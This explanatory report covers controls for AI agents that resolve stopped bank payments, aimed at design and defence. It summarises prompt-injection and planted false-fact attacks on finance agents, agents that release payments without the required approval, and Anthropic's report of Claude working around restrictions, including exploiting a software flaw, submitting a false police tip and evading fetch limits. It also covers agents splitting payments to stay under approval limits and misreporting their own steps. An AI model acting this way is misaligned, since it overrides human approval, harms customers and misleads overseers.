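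One task in the simulation, on verifying a beneficiary, required the agent to keep the funds on hold and arrange for someone to verify the wire instructions. Sol arranged the verification in all eight attempts, Gemini in two, and Opus and Grok in one each. A bank that tests only whether its agent avoids unsafe payments would not notice when customers' money is on hold and nobody is working on the case.

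### Planted instructions and false facts

These errors happened without an attacker, but outsiders can also plant instructions in the invoices and emails that a payment agent reads, which is called prompt injection. It works because a language model receives the bank's instructions and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, and may follow an instruction in the invoice.

*INFUSE* (2026), a test of agents on 40 kinds of task, found that planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of attack runs when a language model judged the outcome, and in 15.4% under a mechanical check. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 27B, which are small and old by late 2026, so the figures do not show how often attacks would succeed against a current leading model. The attacks also disrupted the agents' ordinary work, with GPT-4o-mini's task completion rate falling from 77.5% to 62.6%, as judged by a language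 model.

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a platform that tests agents by attacking them, includes a scenario in which planted content makes a finance agent sell a customer's whole portfolio and send the proceeds to the attacker. The customer has done nothing unusual and does not know about the sale or the transfer.

False information may be a bigger problem than planted commands. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) tested both attacks on simulated trading agents. Planted commands succeeded in 14% of runs on average and false information in 62%. The most direct method, inserting a false fact, succeeded 79% of the time. Trading agents are built to react quickly to news, so an agent that reviews payments might be harder to fool.

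The two attacks call for different defences. A planted command to release the Calder payment can do little if the agent has no power to release it. A forged document that names a harmless owner for Adrion Holdings contains no command. The agent would weigh it as evidence, recommend release and wait for approval as instructed, and the approver would receive a persuasive but wrong file. To defend against this, the bank can check where the evidence came from, for instance by having its software fetch the ownership record directly from the register.

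### Working around a restriction

Agents sometimes get past a restriction without an outsider's help. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported four kinds of such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

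Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. In a separate case, a Claude model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. A bank would want an agent that prepares a payment to stop at a very similar point, so that someone else can release it.

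Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". A pending approval is such a restriction for an agent that has to resolve a stopped payment. The $51,800 transfer fits the description, although the journal records only what the agent did, not why.

These are individual cases, so they give no rate, and Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal. Its response is still relevant to banks because Anthropic, as the model's developer, can retrain it in ways no bank can, yet did not rely on training alone. The company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

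### What an instruction to wait is worth

A bank should tell its agent to wait for approval, because an agent that usually waits causes fewer refused payments and less confusion. Agents followed the approval rule in 214 of the 255 attempts in Bank-World, and a clearer instruction might have raised that number. In a small side experiment, Rupawalla gave agents a list of the outcomes a task required. On one task, they completed the follow-up work in all four runs with the list and in none of the four without it. However, the experiment tested whether agents finished work, not whether they waited for permission, and it had only one run for each combination of model, task and prompt.

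Relying on the instruction is risky. Suppose a bank's agent handles 200 large payments a day and ignores the instruction 1% of the time, far less often than three of the four models did. It would still make two unapproved payments a day, and the bank may be unable to recover either. A newer model may do better, but the bank would have to test this on its own kinds of payment and retest whenever the provider updates the model. More information would not have helped in the reserve case, since the agent had already read that the request was pending.

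*APort Vault* (2026), a study of attacks on a payment agent, distinguishes two ways to stop a transfer. The model can refuse to request it, or separate software can block the request before it reaches the payment tool. According to the study, nearly all published measurement concerns the model. An instruction to wait for approval works only on the model, so if the agent holds a working release entitlement and decides to go ahead, the bank has no further check to stop the payment.

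## Keeping the power to release outside the agent

The agents in Bank-World could send money whether or not anyone had approved it. A bank can instead set up its systems so that an agent cannot release a payment even if it ignores every instruction. The agent writes a proposal, and separate software, called the policy gate, decides whether the payment may go. The gate checks each release against fixed rules and a person's approval, and the agent cannot bypass or change it.

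Security engineers called such a component a reference monitor long before language models existed. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) gives its three requirements: every request has to pass through it, nobody can tamper with it, and people can realistically examine how it works. Rules in the agent's prompt fail the first requirement, as do checks in the software that runs the agent if that software also holds the release entitlement. In the researchers' words, "a component cannot reliably police authority it can also bypass". They call their design Authority–Inference Separation because a model's conclusion that a payment should be sent must not itself give the model authority to send it.

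### What the agent must not hold

An agent can acquire the power to release in three ways, and the bank has to close all of them.

The most obvious is an entitlement on the agent's own user account. An auditor can find it by reading the entitlement table.

The second is a key, a secret that a program uses to prove its identity to the payment system. An agent with no release entitlement may still be able to open a configuration file that contains another program's key and send payments as that program. In one of the cases Anthropic reported, Claude reached data behind an access token, so a bank shouldn't assume an agent won't use a key it finds.

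The third is a network route from the agent's computer to the release function. If the bank's firewall blocks that connection, the agent can do little with a stolen key. In its general advice about agents, IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, similarly recommends limiting their access to tools and outside systems and managing their identities and access rights.

*Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a specification from the company ChainIT, uses two credentials to separate the two kinds of access. The first lets an agent read records and submit proposals during a session, and payment software must reject it as authority to pay. The second authorizes one exact payment and works once. The agent on the Calder case would hold only the first.

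The agent must also have no way to change the gate, including its code, rules, limits, list of approvers and clock. If an agent could raise the threshold for human approval from $100,000 to $300,000, it could get Calder's $250,000 released without having a release entitlement. Gong and colleagues want banks to treat a change to the gate much like a payment, with separate people proposing and approving it and a record of both. Banks should apply the same restrictions to coding agents their engineers use, since an agent that can deploy software to the gate controls it.

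### From proposal to release

Suppose Voskan Marine answers the ownership question the next morning. Two Croatian investors own Adrion Holdings, neither is on a sanctions list, and the bank's sanctions team confirms this and closes its case. The agent can now propose releasing the $250,000. With a policy gate in place, the payment goes through eight steps:

1. The agent writes "release" in the case file, with the payment's reference number and the evidence. It supplies no payee or amount, because the gate reads those from the held payment.
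2. The gate computes a payment digest, a short code, from the payee, account number, amount, currency, date and reference number.
3. The gate runs its rule check. It confirms that the sanctions case is closed and the money is available, and looks up who may approve this amount.
4. The approver's screen displays the payee, account number, amount, currency and date directly from the payment system. The agent's summary appears in a separate box.
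5. The approver confirms on a separate device, which signs the digest.
6. The gate issues a permission that contains the digest, works once and, in this example, expires after ten minutes.
7. When the payment system is about to send the payment, the gate computes the digest again from the outgoing details and compares it with the one in the permission. If everything is in order, it marks the permission as used and releases the payment.
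8. The bank matches the payment network's confirmation with the permission, and investigates any payment that has none.

The gate computes a digest with a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns text of any length into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code. If a single digit changes, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second payment with the same code. The gate has to write the payment details in one fixed format first, because "250000" and "250,000.00" are the same amount but give different codes.

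Anyone who knows a payment's details, including the agent, can compute the digest. That does no harm, because the digest only identifies the payment. The permission also carries the gate's digital signature, which the agent can't produce without the gate's key.

A digest protects only the fields that go into it. If the bank left out the account number, a thief could redirect an approved payment without changing the digest. Blackburn and colleagues include the payer, the source of the funds, the payment network, the fees and a number that never repeats. Without that number (the reference number in the Calder example), two equal instalments to the same supplier on the same day would have the same digest, and one approval could be used for both.

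When an approval covers more fields, more harmless changes cancel it. If Calder's payment misses the day's cut-off, its date moves to the next day and somebody has to approve it again. A bank could avoid this by leaving out the date, which is fairly safe if permissions expire within minutes but not if they last for days.

### The release condition

The gate's decision in step 7 can be written as a formula, in which ∧ means "and":

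Release(p, t) = Rules(p, t) ∧ Bound(k, D(p)) ∧ Entitled(a, p) ∧ Separate(a, p) ∧ (t < expiry(k)) ∧ Unused(k)

- **p** is the payment exactly as the payment system is about to send it, and **t** is the current time.
- **k** is the permission, and **a** is the person who approved the payment.
- **D(p)** is the digest that the gate computes from p at time t.
- **Rules(p, t)** is true if p passes every fixed check at time t, including sanctions screening, limits and available funds.
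- **Bound(k, D(p))** is true if the gate's signature on k is genuine and the digest in k equals D(p).
- **Entitled(a, p)** is true if a may approve a payment of this kind and size.
- **Separate(a, p)** is true if a neither prepared p nor directs the agent that did.
- **t < expiry(k)** is true if the permission has not expired.
- **Unused(k)** is true if no earlier release has used the permission.

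If any of the six conditions is false, the payment stays on hold. No condition depends on the agent's reasons or confidence.

Suppose the approver confirms the $250,000, and an analyst then repairs the payment before it is sent. The analyst has seen Voskan Marine's invoice for $235,000 but not the freight bill, and mistakenly lowers the amount to match the invoice. The digests in this table are invented and shortened.

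| Condition | Payment unchanged at $250,000 | Amount changed to $235,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | True | True |
| Bound | True: 7c1e matches 7c1e | False: e94a does not match 7c1e |
| Entitled | True: the approver's limit is $1 million | True |
| Separate | True | True |
| Not expired | True | True |
| Unused | True | True |
| Result | Release | Refuse |

The payment passes the rule check, and the new amount matches the invoice, which the old one didn't. An ordinary limit would not stop it either, because the approver could have approved much more. Only the digest shows that nobody approved this payment. The gate refuses it, cancels the permission and records "digest mismatch" as the reason. To send $235,000, the bank needs a new approval. The same test would have caught the $51,800 transfer in Bank-World.

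The two published formulas are similar. Gong and colleagues run most of the checks before issuing the permission, which they call a token. At the moment of execution, their software tests only whether the token is genuine, matches the hash of the proposed action, hasn't expired and hasn't been used. Blackburn and colleagues require ten conditions to hold at the moment of payment, two of which address problems that a simple check of rules and limits can miss.

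Evidence can go out of date between approval and release. A sanctions list may change, for example, so the gate has to check how old each piece of evidence is. Blackburn and colleagues accept evidence only if its age, counted from when somebody observed it, is below a maximum. That maximum depends on the type of evidence and the risk. For Calder's payment, the bank might accept a company register extract from the same morning but screen the names again just before release.

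The other concerns limits. Suppose Calder has $300,000 left under its daily limit and two payments of $250,000 are awaiting release. If the gate checks both at the same time, each fits within the remaining $300,000, but together they exceed it by $200,000. The gate can avoid this by reserving $250,000 of the limit for the first payment before issuing its permission. That leaves $50,000, which is too little for the second payment.

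### How approvals go wrong without these parts

Payment details can change between two approvals as well as after the last one. Blackburn and colleagues give the example of a file of ACH payments that needs two approvers. One manager could approve the file at 10:00, an employee could add a payment at 10:30, and a second manager could approve the longer file at 11:00. The log would contain two approvals, but only the second manager would have approved the file that the bank was about to send. Under ChainIT's protocol, the payment software gets no credential until both approvals refer to the same digest.

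**An approval can be reused.** If a permission remains valid after a payment, a program that submits it twice pays the supplier twice. This can happen without an attack, because software often retries a request when it receives no answer, and the first request may have gone through. The gate should mark the permission as used and release the payment in one indivisible step. If it checked first and marked later, two copies arriving together could both pass. After a lost connection, staff should find out whether the first payment went out before they approve another.

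Maker-checker has a new weakness when the maker is software. An employee who both directs an agent and approves payments could tell the agent to propose a payment and then approve the payment themselves. The log would show two identities even though only one person was involved. Separate(a, p) therefore excludes anyone who directs the agent. Gong and colleagues similarly want approvers to be independent of whoever owns the agent's mandate, the document that defines what it may do.

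The agent may also be working under the approver's own login. This can happen when a manager installs an assistant that operates their web browser. Once the manager logs in to the payment system, the assistant can click "approve", and the system records the manager's name. A separate login for the agent doesn't help if it can use the manager's open session. Under ChainIT's protocol, being logged in is never enough to release a payment, for people or for agents. The bank can enforce this by requiring the approver to confirm each payment on a device that the agent can't operate, such as a security key with a button. The device should preferably display the payment details too, since an assistant that controls the browser might alter what the browser shows.

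The approver also has to see the details that the gate will check. Suppose Calder's held payment contained a thief's account number, while the agent's summary showed the correct one from an earlier payment. If the approver saw only the summary, the approval would be bound to the thief's account number, and the gate's digest check would pass. Showing the approver the details from the payment system gives them a chance to notice the wrong number.

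**Payee records can change.** Many payment systems keep each supplier's bank details in a master record, and a payment may contain only the supplier's number. If the digest covers only that number and the system looks up the account just before paying, someone can redirect an approved payment by editing the master record. The digest must therefore cover the account number itself. This won't prevent fraud if a thief got the record changed before the agent prepared the case, because the digest would then protect the wrong account.

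*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a bank agent with tools to start transfers and update payee details. Such an agent could change a payee's account number and then propose a payment that matches the altered record. An agent that prepares exception reviews needs neither tool. The bank should require separate approval for changes to payee records and show the approver any recent change next to the account number.

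**Payments may reach the network by more than one route.** A bank may put an approval gate on the main release function but overlook the manual screen that staff use during outages, or a shared folder from which the payment system collects batch files every hour. An agent that can write to that folder can create payments even without a release entitlement. The safest place for the gate is the last point before the payment network, where every route must pass through it. If an older system makes that impossible, each route needs its own gate.

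Step 8 helps the bank find routes it has missed, since a payment without a permission must have gone around the gate. Matching only works if the bank starts from the network's list of payments sent, because the gate's own records don't include payments that went around it.

A bank also has to decide what happens when the gate fails. Gong and colleagues want the gate to fail closed, releasing nothing until it works again. But a bank with payrolls to send can't wait indefinitely, and staff under pressure will find another way to send them. The researchers therefore want the bank to set up an emergency route in advance, with its own approvers and evidence, and to match emergency payments against the normal records afterwards. The agent should have no access to this route either.

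### A precedent in European payment law

European banks have for years tied each approval to a specific payment. Online banking customers used to confirm payments with one-time codes that worked for any payment. Malicious software on a customer's computer could change the payee and amount in the background, and the customer would then enter a valid code for the thief's payment.

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive addressed this with a requirement called dynamic linking, and the detailed rules have applied since September 2019. When a customer makes a remote electronic payment that requires strong authentication, the bank must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both and becomes invalid if either changes. The bank may accept each code only once. The payment digest and single-use permission apply the same idea to a bank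 employee's approval.

The rule protects the customer who pays, so it does not itself cover that approval. It also allows exceptions for some secure corporate payment systems. It is weaker for batches, because the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees but not to each payee's share. If somebody changed only the shares after approval, as in the partners' $40,000 in Bank-World, the code would still be valid, but a digest of the complete file would no longer match.

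### Singapore's framework

The best-known published design for this kind of gate is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued it in July 2026. MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR is not binding, and the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

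SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components. For Calder's payment, they would work roughly like this:

- The **agent identity** component confirms that the proposal comes from an agent on the bank's register, before the software checks anything else.
- The **controls repository** holds the bank's rules, which might include one that a person must approve any release above $100,000.
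- The **disposition engine** checks the proposal against those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- The **audit log** records the decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

"Escalate" pauses the action until a person approves it, and is the right outcome for Calder's payment. "Observe" lets the action proceed and flags it for review, which is too late for a Fedwire transfer. A bank that adopts SAFR can therefore still let an agent release payments alone, depending on the rules it puts in the repository. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that the framework uses to choose an outcome: how reversible the action is, how much money is at stake, how badly the action could affect a customer, how sensitive regulators are to it, and how unusual it is.

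Some SAFR controls are exact, such as a limit on the amount, and others are probabilistic, such as a judgment about the quality of the evidence. A bank can use both in a gate as long as the probabilistic controls can only stop a payment. If a model's favourable assessment of the evidence could replace a human approval, one model would be checking another and no person would control the payment.

The agent submits its proposal in a "governance envelope", a record of the proposed action, the reasons for it, and the evidence behind it. Boksic reports a warning in the white paper that an attacker could plant instructions that make an agent fabricate a consistent account of its own steps. Boksic's employer, Treblle, benefits from this warning because it sells software that records traffic between programs. The warning is still sound, since agents misreport their work even without an attacker.

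Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to connect an agent to the framework. The agent can produce the governance record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept its calls to other systems. If the agent has no other connection to the payment system, a gateway is better for payments because it doesn't depend on the agent to report its actions in advance.

Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that companies have tested SAFR in payments and treasury operations, but gives no results. The tests show that the companies consider the framework usable, but not how many bad payments it would stop. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that any gate decides on one action at a time, so outsiders can't tell from its decisions what the agent as a whole is permitted to do. The paper proposes publishing a statement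 of the agent's permitted scope, which the gate then enforces. A bank could give its auditors this statement to compare with the gate's rules.

### A test with 36 attacks

Gong and colleagues built a working prototype of their design, with a separate gate and single-use tokens, and compared it with two weaker arrangements. In the first, the agent could reach the payment function directly. In the second, the software running the agent checked each action beforehand, but nothing checked it again at execution.

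The researchers wrote 12 scenarios and applied them to treasury, trade finance, lending and investment, which gave 48 cases. Eight were legitimate actions, and all three arrangements accepted them. Another 36 were attacks:

| Attack | Cases | Accepted with direct access | Accepted with checks in the agent's software | Accepted with a separate gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount too high, wrong asset, expired mandate or missing approval | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
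| Out-of-date policy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Planted instruction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Recipient or payment route changed after the check | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Token or approval used twice | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 36 | 20 | 0 |

The middle arrangement is the most informative because a bank could easily mistake it for sufficient. It missed all 12 cases in which somebody changed an action after the check or reused an approval, but it caught every missing approval and every excessive amount, which are the first things a bank would test.

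The zero in the last column is much weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fed fixed cases to their own program, with no language model involved, so the result mostly confirms that the program works as designed. They say themselves that rates of exactly zero or 100% are expected when a mechanism is either mandatory or missing. The tests also omit cases that matter for a bank. None of the eight changes made after the check altered the amount, which is what changes in the Calder example, although the same hash comparison should catch that. The researchers didn't test simultaneous requests, stolen keys, colluding employees or a compromised gate. They also didn't attack the manual route, where a determined insider would probably start.

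In the remaining four cases, the software executed the action correctly but the intended result did not follow, as when a provider never delivered a service. Both weaker arrangements marked the work as complete, while the prototype kept it open and recorded who had the authority to write off the loss. The equivalent for a stopped payment is to leave the case open until the bank has matched the confirmation with the permission.

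Gong and colleagues also suggest recording permissions on a blockchain, so that organizations that don't share a database can verify them. They concede this adds less when one institution controls all the systems involved. A bank usually does control them all, so an ordinary protected database is enough.

### Designs without test results

*Provable Compliance* is a specification written by five executives of ChainIT, the company that hopes to sell the product. It contains no test results, but it includes an unusually frank table of what exists. ChainIT lists its identity records, authority records and rules engine as in production. The record of each compliance decision is still in development. The connection that passes this decision to the payment authorization is only proposed, as is the arrangement for manual review and overrides. Enforcement in partners' payment systems depends on those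 partners. A bank could use the specification as a checklist, but not yet as evidence that such a system works.

In one of its examples, Jane, a finance director, proposes a wire of $60,000. She can authorize up to $100,000, but anything above $25,000 needs a second approver. Even if the payment passes every sanctions and customer check, it can't leave until that approver has confirmed it, the digest matches and the software has reserved the amount under the limit. In another example, Jane has authorized an agent to spend up to $5,000 per payment on cloud services, and the agent pays a $3,800 bill with no further approval.

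Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, approach the question from the customer's side. They propose a standard for people who hire agents to handle their money, in which an underwriter can agree to cover losses in return for a premium. Separate software releases the customer's money only when it has the right signatures. With H for the human customer, A for an assistant agent acting for that customer and U for the underwriter, the rule is:

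- If the customer deals directly: H or U.
- If an assistant acts for the customer: A and (H or U).

The second rule always requires two parties to sign, as maker-checker does, but A and U are enough to satisfy it, so the money can move without a person approving that release. The human signature is essential only if there is no insurance, when the customer must explicitly accept the whole risk. The researchers' simulation covers the standard's effects on customers, service providers and adoption, but does not test whether an attacker could get around the signatures.

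This may be sensible for the researchers' own example, a $10 currency exchange with a 20-cent premium, but it is a poor model for the Calder payment. An insurer could repay $250,000 that went to a thief, but it could not undo a payment to a sanctioned person or take over the bank's legal duty to block it. A bank that wants a person to control releases has to make H compulsory, as in "A and H". It can add other signatures, but none may replace H.

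None of the four designs requires a person to approve every payment. SAFR has an auto-execute option, ChainIT's agent pays its $3,800 bill without a person's approval, and Gong and colleagues expect routine, low-risk actions to be cleared by rules alone. Each design includes a point where the bank can require approval, and the bank decides when to do so.

### What a valid approval proves

When the gate releases Calder's payment, the bank has strong evidence that someone using an entitled person's device approved exactly that payee, account and amount shortly before the money left. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't prevent coercion or collusion among people who satisfy its formal rules, and no gate can.

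The gate also can't verify that the payment was right. If the document about Adrion Holdings was a forgery, the payment would still pass every test, because the sanctions case is closed, the approver is entitled and the digests match. The double fees in Bank-World would also pass once a manager had approved each posting. Gong and colleagues distinguish what software can enforce, such as the number of signatures, from what it can only record. Whether an approver understood the decision belongs to the second group. The gate records an approval clicked after two seconds as just as valid as one given after twenty minutes spent on the ownership of Adrion Holdings.

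## Which payments a person must approve

A policy gate can make any payment wait for a person's approval, but the bank has to decide which ones should. If every stopped payment waits, someone will spend part of the morning approving a $40 refund that lacked a bank code, and will have less time for Calder's $250,000. If too few wait, people will have little real control over the money. The bank therefore needs rules for which stopped payments a person must approve, which the gate can release under limits that people set beforehand, and which it must block.

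### Sorting stopped payments

An invented bank might use the rules in this table. All the amounts and periods are illustrative.

| What the gate checks | Release under preset limits | A person approves | Refuse to release for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, if the payment is final once sent | Up to $5,000 | Above $5,000 | Above the customer's funds and credit |
| Amount, if staff can still withdraw the payment that day | Up to $20,000 | Above $20,000 | Above the customer's funds and credit |
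| Payee | Same account number for at least 90 days | New payee, or a recent change of account number | Account that the bank has linked to fraud |
| Reason for the stop | Missing bank code that software can look up | Fraud hold, possible duplicate or limit breach | Unresolved sanctions match |
| Customer | Established business with regular payments | New customer, or one who recently lost money to fraud | Account under a court freeze |
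| Evidence | Every required record is on file | The records disagree | A required record is missing |

The gate applies the strictest result from any row. For example, a person must approve a $900 payment to a supplier of ten years if the supplier's account number changed last week. If the bank instead added up points for each factor, the ten good years might outweigh the new account number, which is what a thief posing as a known supplier relies on.

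Refusing to release a payment usually means keeping it on hold, because returning the money may be illegal if there is a sanctions match. Each refusal also needs a named person and a date for the next step, or the payment may stay on hold with no one acting on it, as often happened in Bank-World.

The gate should take all of these facts from the bank's own records. If it used the agent's file for the last row, an agent could bypass the approver by writing "all evidence on file".

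In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) propose a similar division for payments in general. They put agents in one layer and settlement in another, with a layer of fixed rules between them. The rules can limit how much is spent, how quickly payments follow one another, and who may receive money. People exercise judgment when they write the rules, and software then applies them the same way every time. The note offers a conceptual framework without test results, and most of its examples are agents that shop or pay for customers.

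### Split payments and cumulative limits

A limit on each payment is easy to get around. Suppose a dishonest supplier wants $48,000 from a customer it has dealt with for years. A single false invoice for that amount would go to a person, but the supplier could send ten for $4,800 each. All ten would fall below the $5,000 limit, and the gate would release them if nothing else about them looked unusual.

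The bank can answer this with cumulative limits, which count what has already gone out. If the gate may release at most $10,000 to one payee in any seven days, the first two payments pass, for a total of $9,600. The third would bring the total to $14,400, so it goes to a person. Different ways of splitting the money call for different totals:

| The gate adds up | What this catches |
|---|---|
| Payments from one customer to one account | A large payment split into small ones |
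| All payments from one customer | Money spread across several accounts |
| Payments from all customers to one account | A thief who collects from many victims |
| Everything released without a person | An agent that repeats one mistake across the bank |

The gate should always total payments over a period counted back from the current moment. If the total resets at midnight instead, a thief can take $10,000 at 23:58 and another $10,000 at 00:02. A supplier could still collect $9,600 every week without approval, so the bank also needs a second limit over a longer period, such as $20,000 in 90 days.

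An agent can also split a payment without meaning to deceive anyone. If it has learned that a $48,000 payment needs approval, it might propose ten smaller ones because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

When a cumulative limit sends a payment to a person, the approver needs to see every payment in the group. The third invoice for $4,800 looks as ordinary as the first two, and only the series is suspicious. Many series are legitimate. If a customer is paying for a machine in ten instalments, the approver can approve the full schedule once, including every date, amount and account number, and the gate can check each instalment against it.

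### When a review is worth its cost

The $5,000 limit in the table comes from a calculation with four quantities. Let p be the chance that an agent's proposal to release a payment is wrong, L the loss if the bank follows a wrong proposal, d the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review.

Without a review, the bank can expect to lose p × L. With one, it pays c and still loses money on the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The review is the cheaper choice when

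p × d × L > c

Suppose p is 0.5%, d is 60% and c is $15, the cost of six minutes of an analyst's time at $150 an hour, including overheads. Then p × d is 0.003, and the review saves more than it costs when L is more than $15 ÷ 0.003, or $5,000. On average, the $15 review would save $3 on a possible loss of $1,000 and $750 on Calder's $250,000.

These figures are illustrative, and the threshold is very sensitive to them:

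| Case | p | d | c | Review if the loss could exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5% | 60% | $15 | $5,000 |
| Kind of payment the agent often gets wrong | 5% | 60% | $15 | $500 |
| Kind of payment the agent rarely gets wrong | 0.05% | 60% | $15 | $50,000 |
| Reviewers who miss most errors | 0.5% | 20% | $15 | $15,000 |

As the last row shows, the formula leads to fewer reviews when reviewers get worse, although the bank might do better to find out why they miss so much.

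L is the loss, which can differ a lot from the amount of the payment. If staff can withdraw a $20,000 payment until the evening and would notice three-quarters of the errors by then, the expected loss from a wrong release is $5,000. The invented bank therefore allows a higher limit for such payments. A $50,000 payment sent by mistake to an honest supplier can cause a smaller loss than an $8,000 payment to a fraudster, because the supplier will probably return the money and the fraudster will probably keep nearly all of it.

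For a split payment, L should be the possible loss on the whole group. Reviewing the ten false invoices together costs more than $15, but it protects $48,000. The cost of a review should also include the cost of stopping good payments by mistake. If that happens to 2% of good payments at a cost of $100 each, c rises by about $2 and the threshold rises to about $5,700.

The formula uses averages, which can hide two problems. A bank may fear one loss of $5 million much more than a thousand losses of $5,000, so it can reasonably set a lower threshold. Errors also cluster, as they did in Bank-World. If an agent starts misreading one kind of small payment, all of its mistakes may fall below the threshold, where no person reviews them. The bank should therefore have people check a random sample of the payments that the gate released on its own, including some from each kind of exception.

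### Legal duties have no threshold

The formula does not work for sanctions alerts, because US law requires a bank to block money meant for a blocked person, however small the sum. With the starting figures, reviewing an alert on a $200 payment would save an average of 60 cents, so the formula would have the bank release the payment without review. If the bank did so to save $15, it would be accepting that it would break the law whenever the payee was a blocked person.

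Adding the likely fine to L doesn't solve this. A large enough fine would push most alerts above the threshold, but a low enough p would bring them back below it, and the bank would still be treating a prohibition as an expense. The gate needs a separate rule against releasing payments that have an unresolved sanctions match, are subject to a court freeze, or lack the customer's authorization.

The law forbids paying a blocked person, but a human doesn't have to read every alert that turns out to be false. A fixed rule, such as the comparison of birth dates that Huyut tested, can resolve some of them. The bank may consider cost when choosing between methods that are reliable enough, but not as a reason to leave an alert unresolved.

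### Why an agent's confidence is a poor estimate of p

An agent will readily supply a number for p, such as "99% confident" at the end of its proposal. That number is more text from the same model. Before using the number to send only the less confident proposals to a person, the bank needs to check that about one in a hundred of the proposals marked 99% turn out to be wrong.

A confidence score that passed this test last month can still fail on a forged document, because a good forgery makes the agent more confident and the proposal more likely to be wrong. If the agent never opened the company register, a contradiction there can't lower the score. Using the score to decide whether a person looks at a payment also gives fraudsters a reason to write documents that raise it.

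A low confidence score is more useful than a high one. In its June 2026 draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, gives a low score as one example of when a person should intervene. A bank can safely use the score only to add reviews, so a high score should never remove one.

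The bank should estimate p from its own results. People should check a sample of proposals thoroughly, without the time pressure of the daily queue, and count the errors. If they check 600 proposals of one kind and find no errors, the bank can be about 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.5%. This result applies only to that kind of exception and that version of the model, so the bank has to repeat the check for a new kind of payment or after a model update. It also has to wait before finalizing the count, because some frauds come to light only weeks after the payment is released.

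### What 2,000 exceptions a day require

Suppose a bank has 2,000 exceptions a day and a person spends six minutes on each. That is 200 hours of review a day. If each reviewer can do seven hours of concentrated work a day, the bank needs about 29 reviewers, plus cover for holidays and illness. These figures and the ones that follow are illustrative.

At two minutes each, the same queue takes about 67 hours, which is work for ten people. Two minutes is barely enough to read the Calder file, let alone open the register extract, but a manager who bought an AI agent to save money may find the shorter review attractive because the agent has already gathered the evidence. With p at 0.5%, the 2,000 proposals contain ten wrong ones on an average day. Reviewers who catch 60% of them would find six, but hurried reviewers would find only two if their catch rate fell to 20%.

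The bank would not detect this change from the review formula. When a review takes two minutes, c falls to $5, and the threshold is still $5 ÷ (0.005 × 0.2) = $5,000. A person still approves every payment above that threshold, but four more wrong payments leave the bank each day.

Ten people could instead spend six minutes on each of 700 payments. If the bank chose the 700 at random, they would catch about two errors a day, no better than before. But if it chose the 700 riskiest, and those accounted for 90% of the expected loss, reviewers who caught 60% of the errors would prevent about 54% of the loss, compared with 20% if the same ten people rushed through all 2,000. No person would look at the other 1,300 before release, so the bank would have to release them under preset limits or keep them on hold.

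A bank also needs more reviewers at its busiest hours than the daily total suggests. If 800 of the 2,000 exceptions arrive in the last two hours before a payment deadline, spending six minutes on each would take 40 people. Ten people would have a minute and a half per exception. A bank that can't bring in more staff at those times should decide beforehand which less urgent payments it will let miss the deadline.

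### When there are only seconds

Some payments must be completed too quickly for a person to review them, however many reviewers a bank has. Under the European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, adopted in 2024, the payee's bank must make the money from an instant euro transfer available within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. A six-minute review would take 36 times the time allowed. Euro-area banks have had to let customers send such payments since October 2025.

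A partial name match in sanctions screening could hold up an instant payment until an analyst reviewed it. The regulation instead requires banks that offer instant payments to check their own customers against the EU's lists of people and organizations whose assets are frozen, at least once a day and immediately after a new listing takes effect. Banks may not screen the payer and payee against those lists again while an instant payment is under way, so the payer's bank relies on the payee's bank to have screened the payee.

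An analyst who investigates a partial match can therefore work on the customer's file for hours without holding up any payment. The change covers only the EU's own asset freezes, so other obligations, such as sanctions under national law, still apply. It also works only because every bank in the system has to screen its customers, so a bank in Ohio can't rely on it for a payment to Istanbul.

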